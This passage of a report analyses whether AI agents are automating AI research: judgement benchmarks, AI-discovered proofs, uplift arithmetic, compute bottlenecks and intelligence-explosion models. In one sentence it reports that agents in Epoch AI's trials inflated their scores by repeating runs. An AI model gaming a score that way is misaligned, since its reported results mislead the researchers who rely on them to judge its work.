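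This is the best result for autonomy among the scored trials, because the agents formed hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents worked for about ten times as many hours as the humans. The method also did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses. The score did not measure transfer, though a researcher would want to know about it before calling the problem solved.

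### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement one decision at a time. It searched records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026 for moments when a researcher took a detour, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had proposed the better step.

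Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the 129 comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With so few cases, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic says it deliberately chose moments when the human had gone wrong, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the human's next step was good, the models won only about 20% of the time. If all of a researcher's decisions were of these two kinds, and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview, the model would win more than half of all comparisons only if over two thirds of the decisions were detours. The share for Anthropic's researchers is presumably lower.

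Another weakness is that the judge may favour suggestions that sound like its own, although the 20% result shows that it doesn't always prefer the model's. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had the actual result of the human's choice but had to predict the result of the alternative. Reasonable research suggestions often fail for reasons that nobody could have foreseen.

The comparison is more useful as a measure of change between models, because they all faced the same moments. Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a chain of such decisions, so a model that gets better at single steps should get better at whole investigations. That is plausible, but the test left out some of what a project requires. Anthropic had already found the moments when a decision mattered, whereas an agent working alone has to notice them itself. The models were also looking at someone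 else's work. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to question conclusions they had drawn themselves days earlier, and they did not do so even when their own reviewer advised it.

A series of individually good decisions can also produce a bad project. The agents in the shadow evaluations began with hypotheses that experts respected, and a judge might well have approved of many of their later steps, such as adding a caveat in reply to a criticism. Their mistake was to keep making small corrections when the whole approach had failed. A better test would continue the project for several days from both the model's step and the human's, then compare the results, but this would take far more resources than asking a judge.

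### Proofs without human help

The strongest evidence for autonomy comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method for solving it takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this hypothesis by finding algorithms whose running time grows more slowly. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of its algorithm with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

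A month later, a startup's research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of quantum computers. It ran on a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

These results show that AI can do more than recombine what people already know how to do, since experts had worked on both problems for years without success. The study that found only three new approaches out of 252 used older models and tasks that known methods could solve, which probably had much to do with how few it found. The leading companies' internal models are stronger than the public models in any of the trials above, so those trials may understate what these companies' agents can now do in AI research.

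In one respect, the proofs show less autonomy than a research project would, because the questions were already famous and nobody had to decide whether they were worth asking. Companies also tend to announce the problems their models solve and say less about the ones they don't, which leaves outsiders unsure how often such attempts succeed, even if the published proofs are correct.

### Whether success with checkable answers carries over

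A proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows, so a system can try thousands of arguments and quickly discard the bad ones. Experiments in AI research are slower and can mislead. Suppose that 1% of ideas for improving a model work, and that a small experiment detects 80% of the good ones but also passes 5% of the bad ones by chance. Out of 1,000 ideas, 8 good ones and about 50 bad ones will pass, so only about one in seven of the apparent successes is real. An agent that produces ideas ten times as fast also produces ten times as many false successes, and separating them from the real ones may take much larger training runs.

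Someone then has to judge which results deserve an expensive test, and whether a gain in a small model will carry over to a large one. The trials suggest agents are weak at this. Epoch AI's agents inflated their scores by repeating runs, and Anthropic's weak-to-strong method did not clearly work at full scale.

Some AI research, such as making a training program run faster, is much closer to mathematics. On Anthropic's standard test of this task, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, but the people and the models in this comparison start from the same code.

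A task can be called "open-ended" and still have a clear test of success. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In the company's example, Claude had to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and it found the setting responsible in about two hours. Nobody told Claude where to look, but it could tell whether it had the answer by checking if the jobs still crashed, and the agents in the shadow evaluations never had such a signal.

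The effect of this on the speed of AI research depends on how much of that research has a usable score. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. It says most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. On this view, models may also acquire research judgement, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked.

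*AI as Normal Technology* expects faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency but doubts that it will spread to AI research as a whole. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write that AI could become ever better at finding improvements to algorithms, and so speed up its own development, without improving as much at other valuable work. Or it could become good at only some kinds of improvement, and the rest would slow its development. They mention a "lack of taste" in AI agents as one reason human researchers might remain a bottleneck.

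Nobody outside the companies can yet say which case is closer to the truth, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. METR found that AI at Anthropic has so far helped mainly by assisting people, which is consistent with agents doing the checkable work and researchers judging the results. A company could estimate how far this division of labour might go by listing the improvements that went into its latest model and asking whether an agent could have found each one using a reliable score that takes few resources to compute.

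## How much faster researchers must work for progress to double

AI speeds up research mostly by adding labour, but better models also depend on chips. To double a company's pace of progress, AI therefore has to make its researchers much more than twice as productive. The day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Cotra estimated that they would need to be about ten times as productive.

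### Cotra's calculation

Companies make models more capable by training them with more computing power and by finding better methods. Anthropic sometimes calls better methods "compute multipliers", because they have the same effect as extra chips. Researchers can speed up only the search for better methods, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, those methods have to account for all of the extra progress.

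Suppose better methods used to supply a share *s* of the growth in capability, and training compute supplied the rest. If methods now improve *x* times as fast, the new pace is *xs* + (1 − *s*) times the old one. The pace doubles when *x* = (1 + *s*)/*s*. Methods must therefore improve 3 times as fast if they used to supply half of the growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

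Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, and combines them with the Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa used for code and other work. Methods then improve in proportion to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If AI adds only labour, labour must grow by the square of the improvement factor. A 2.5- to 3-fold improvement therefore requires 6.25 to 9 times as much labour, and Cotra's wider range of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times as much.

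Cotra's last adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. Companies used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. After several months, she thinks the uplift may need to be about 10, though she considers much higher or lower figures plausible. An uplift of 10 means that everyone at Anthropic would think, read and do everything else ten times as fast, which the company probably couldn't have matched no matter how many people it hired.

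Cotra notes that 10 is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, but the match is weak support because people who answer about the tasks they do now can truthfully report 12 when AI has raised the value of their work only about fivefold. An uplift of 5 would make methods improve 2.2 times as fast and raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, which is about what METR's estimates imply for AI's own contribution at Anthropic. The evidence is therefore as consistent with an uplift of 5 as with Cotra's 10.

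### Changing the assumptions

The table shows the uplift needed to double the speed of progress under other assumptions, without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. Labour's weight is its exponent in the Cobb-Douglas formula, which is one half in Cotra's version.

| Share of growth from methods | Methods must improve | Uplift if labour's weight is 2/3 | Weight 1/2 | Weight 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
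| 1/3 | 4 times as fast | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 1/2 | 3 times as fast | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 2/3 | 2.5 times as fast | 4 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 4/5 | 2.25 times as fast | 3.4 | 5.1 | 11 |

Labour's weight may well be below one half. If a company spends sensibly, an input's weight equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), a study of computer vision, also found that deep-learning research relies notably more on capital than traditional research does.

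In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would trade either 30% of computing power or 40% of headcount for coding agents. If those are worth the same, labour's weight is about 0.41, and doubling progress takes an uplift of 9 to 14. But the headcount answer also suggests that a team with agents and 60% of its staff would do as well as the full team without agents. That is an uplift of only about 1.7, which would raise the overall pace by 15% to 20% on Cotra's formula. These are quick answers to a hypothetical question, so they are weak evidence.

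The required uplift also depends on how much overall progress has actually sped up. With equal weights and half of growth coming from methods, a 1.3-fold speedup requires an uplift of about 2.6, and a 3-fold speedup requires 25. METR would not be surprised by either speedup.

The allowance for harder ideas is the least certain part of the calculation. Suppose methods used to become three times as efficient each year, which required research effort to triple each year too. If methods then improve twice as fast for six months, they end up 1.7 times as efficient as under the old trend, and each further gain takes 1.7 times as much effort. Labour has to rise by the square of that, so the required uplift grows from 4 to 12. If methods improve three times as fast, the required uplift grows from 9 to 81 in the same six months.

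An uplift of 81 is hard to believe. If Anthropic has kept up a doubled pace for that long, then probably well over half of its growth comes from methods, or the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than assumed here, or something besides AI contributed to the speedup.

### When faster researchers have to wait for chips

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. This is true to some extent, since a researcher with more time can choose experiments more carefully, or predict the result of a large run from several small ones. But if every idea eventually needs a large test, researchers who think ten times as fast will mostly add to the queue for the cluster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that software improvements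 alone could set off runaway progress.

If the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is below 1, labour can't easily replace experiment compute, so extra labour can speed up progress only to a limit. With equal weights on labour and compute, even infinitely fast researchers can't make methods improve more than 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) times as fast on the same chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | Most that labour alone can speed up methods | Uplift needed for 2.5 times | Uplift needed for 3 times |
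| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No gain | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 2 times | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.6 | 2.8 times | 40 | Impossible |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 9.4 | 17 |
| 1 | No limit | 6.3 | 9 |
| 2 | No limit | 4.7 | 6.1 |

The required uplift hardly depends on the elasticity when it is above 1, but as the elasticity falls below 1, the required uplift rises steeply until no uplift is enough. At 0.5, faster researchers could raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 at most. So if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic by adding labour, the elasticity there is probably higher than 0.5. But METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Anthropic may also have given its researchers many more chips for experiments, or AI may have reduced the compute each experiment needs.

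Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably good substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58.

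They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. This time the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The same data therefore suggest that labour can replace compute either easily or not at all, depending on how large an experiment has to be.

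The data are also poor. There are 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most of them, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They call this the coarsest of their variables. A company could get better data by randomly giving some teams extra people and others extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be much cheaper.

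### Whether a doubling sustains itself

AI can double the pace of progress without making it self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even with no more people or chips. Suppose a company's people and new chips produce one unit of improvement a month. Each unit makes its AI better at research, which brings another half unit, then a quarter, and so on. The total is two units a month, double what it would be without AI's help, but it stays at two. If the company stopped hiring and buying chips, progress would gradually slow. Progress would accelerate by itself only if each unit brought more than one further unit.

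Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong this loop is. They multiply three quantities, and progress is self-sustaining if the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, meaning how fast methods improve relative to the growth in research effort. They put it at about 1, since both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much better methods raise a model's capability. Multiplying effective compute by *e*, about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much each extra point increases research effort, which nobody has measured. For the product to exceed 1, each point would have to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

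For comparison, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift with Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was not yet self-sustaining, but they expect the gain per point to rise.

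The real return was probably below 9%, because staff tend to overestimate their uplift and research effort includes experiments as well as labour. If labour has a weight of one half, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, or 4.4% a point. Later figures don't show an obvious rise in the return. Between March and October, staff estimates tripled while Anthropic's index rose by about 17 points at its recent pace, so the estimates grew by nearly 7% a point. This is only a rough check, because the index and the groups of staff differ.

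The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of how fast methods improve range from 3 to 10 times a year. At the top of that range, with research effort still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%. The reported uplift would then exceed the threshold, though it would still fall short after adjusting for labour's weight.

Cunningham and colleagues also weigh evidence that doesn't depend on their calibration, some of which suggests an acceleration. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company wouldn't move scarce chips to agents on that scale unless it thought they were worth it. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028 at 60%.

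Their main counterargument is that compute is in short supply. One study they cite found that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Many improvements may therefore help only if training runs keep growing. Power and money may in turn limit growth in chips, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

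Data could also limit progress. Filtering bad text out of the training data helps only once, but AI may be able to keep building new training environments.

AI could also cause a burst of growth that soon ends. If one part of training already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that part's efficiency. Similarly, if half of the computing power in training goes to a process that AI can't improve, even eliminating the other half would only double the efficiency of the whole.

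### Returns to research after full automation

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen once AI can do all of the research and the number of chips stays fixed. In its analysis, the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

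The report illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, and four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings together would then take eight months, though in practice physical limits would prevent this.

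More generally, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. An *r* of 0.7 fails the test for self-sustaining acceleration, because each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. But if the first doubling took a month, software would still improve about 30-fold within a year.

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing growth in a field's research effort with improvement in its software. Estimates include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They see about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration, and think better chip designs or automated chip factories would be more likely to sustain one.

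In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that values between 1.2 and 1.9 would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. They add that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to trigger this acceleration.

Forethought's central estimate of the return to research is close to the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use. Forethought is more optimistic about acceleration because it assumes that AI does all the research, so doubling the AI's efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Today a better model raises research effort by less, because people still do part of the work.

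The estimates of *r* come from fields where the number of human researchers grew gradually, so a sudden increase to millions of AI researchers might bring less progress than they suggest. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts of automated research wrongly assume any number of researchers can work in parallel without losing effectiveness. It concludes that an explosion is still likely, but that its timing is much harder to predict.

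### Agents that run out of easy improvements

There is a stage between AI that helps people and AI that replaces them, when agents make some discoveries on their own and then get stuck. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent at this stage to a robot picking apples. The robot works cheaply and finds apples that people have missed, but it can't reach the top of the tree. People can reach every apple but pick more slowly.

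If agents can reach a share *λ* of the apples, the share still on the tree is

*λ*e^(−*hH* − *aA*) + (1 − *λ*)e^(−*hH*)

Here *H* and *A* are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *h* and *a* are the rates at which each finds apples. Suppose agents can reach only the lower half of the tree but find apples there ten times as fast as people for the same money. A company should spend only on agents until they have picked eight ninths of the low apples. So few low apples then remain that the same money spent on people, who can search the whole tree, finds apples just as fast. All spending after that should go to people.

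In the spring of 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents got stuck after improving an already well-optimised program by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. Running the same agent for twice as long doesn't double the benefit. Agents therefore make progress jump without changing how fast people progress afterwards.

Each new model can find improvements that the previous one couldn't, which causes another jump in progress. If companies release models every few months, the jumps may look like one smooth, faster trend. A measured doubling in the speed of progress could therefore come from agents that still depend on people, but it would last only as long as each new model found enough new improvements. The process sustains itself if every doubling of the agents' time horizon lets them more than double the time horizon of the next generation. This depends on how many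 undiscovered improvements are just beyond the agents' current abilities.

The early evidence fits the model well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on training a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 useful ones, which together cut training time by 11%. Karpathy had missed them but didn't consider them groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each, while Muon, a training method invented by people, saved 21%.

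Agents' reach has grown since then. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record in a similar contest, and AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was a hard problem. That result also conflicts with the model's assumption that people can reach everything agents can until agents become superhuman. Agents already surpass people on some hard problems while failing at ordinary research decisions. The model also leaves out the help AI gives to people, which METR found to be AI's main contribution at Anthropic.

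### What full autonomy changes

Full autonomy would remove the limit in the apple-picking model, since agents could reach everything that people can, and no research task would have to wait for a person. But progress can accelerate before that point. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that AI progress can become self-sustaining even if people always keep some of the tasks, provided that the share they keep shrinks fast enough.

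In Tadepalli's model, if people must do a share *q* of research tasks, AI can multiply research output by at most *q*^(−1/(1 − *σ*)), where *σ* now measures how well one task can replace another. With *σ* at 0, this is Amdahl's law, and AI must be able to do 90% of tasks for a tenfold gain. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the requirement falls to 59%. So even Cotra's tenfold uplift could occur while people still did about two fifths of the tasks, including most of the important decisions.

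As AI takes over more tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work, so AI must also produce more research from each chip. Tadepalli estimates the return on this efficiency at 1.07, just above the required 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The return on AI's ability to take over new tasks is 3.45, so efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. That share was 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest, so better data on efficiency could change the forecast in either direction.

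Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, and leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, which full autonomy would not solve. Whitfill and Wu assume an AI that can perfectly replace human researchers. Even then, if labour and experiment compute are poor substitutes for each other, progress in their model can't become self-sustaining except under conditions in which human researchers could have achieved the same without AI. An autonomous AI researcher also has to wait for training runs, which can take three months or more, and finds the easy ideas first, as people do.

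### What forecasters expected in 2025

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute grew ninefold in a normal year, as in Anthropic's example, it would have to grow 729-fold a year for two years. The median expert gave this tripling in speed a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

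The doubling at Anthropic a year later makes those forecasts look low, though it doesn't settle the question. METR measured the doubling against a later and probably faster baseline. If progress between March 2024 and October 2025 was already one and a half times as fast as in the forecasters' baseline period, a further doubling would make it three times as fast. The faster pace would also have to last two years, and METR has so far measured it for one year at a single company.

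The survey also asked how the forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. With so few participants, a few different answers could shift these medians, but superforecasters evidently saw success on such projects as an important step towards much faster progress. At Anthropic, the pace of progress doubled before any published trial had shown agents outperforming researchers on projects of this kind.
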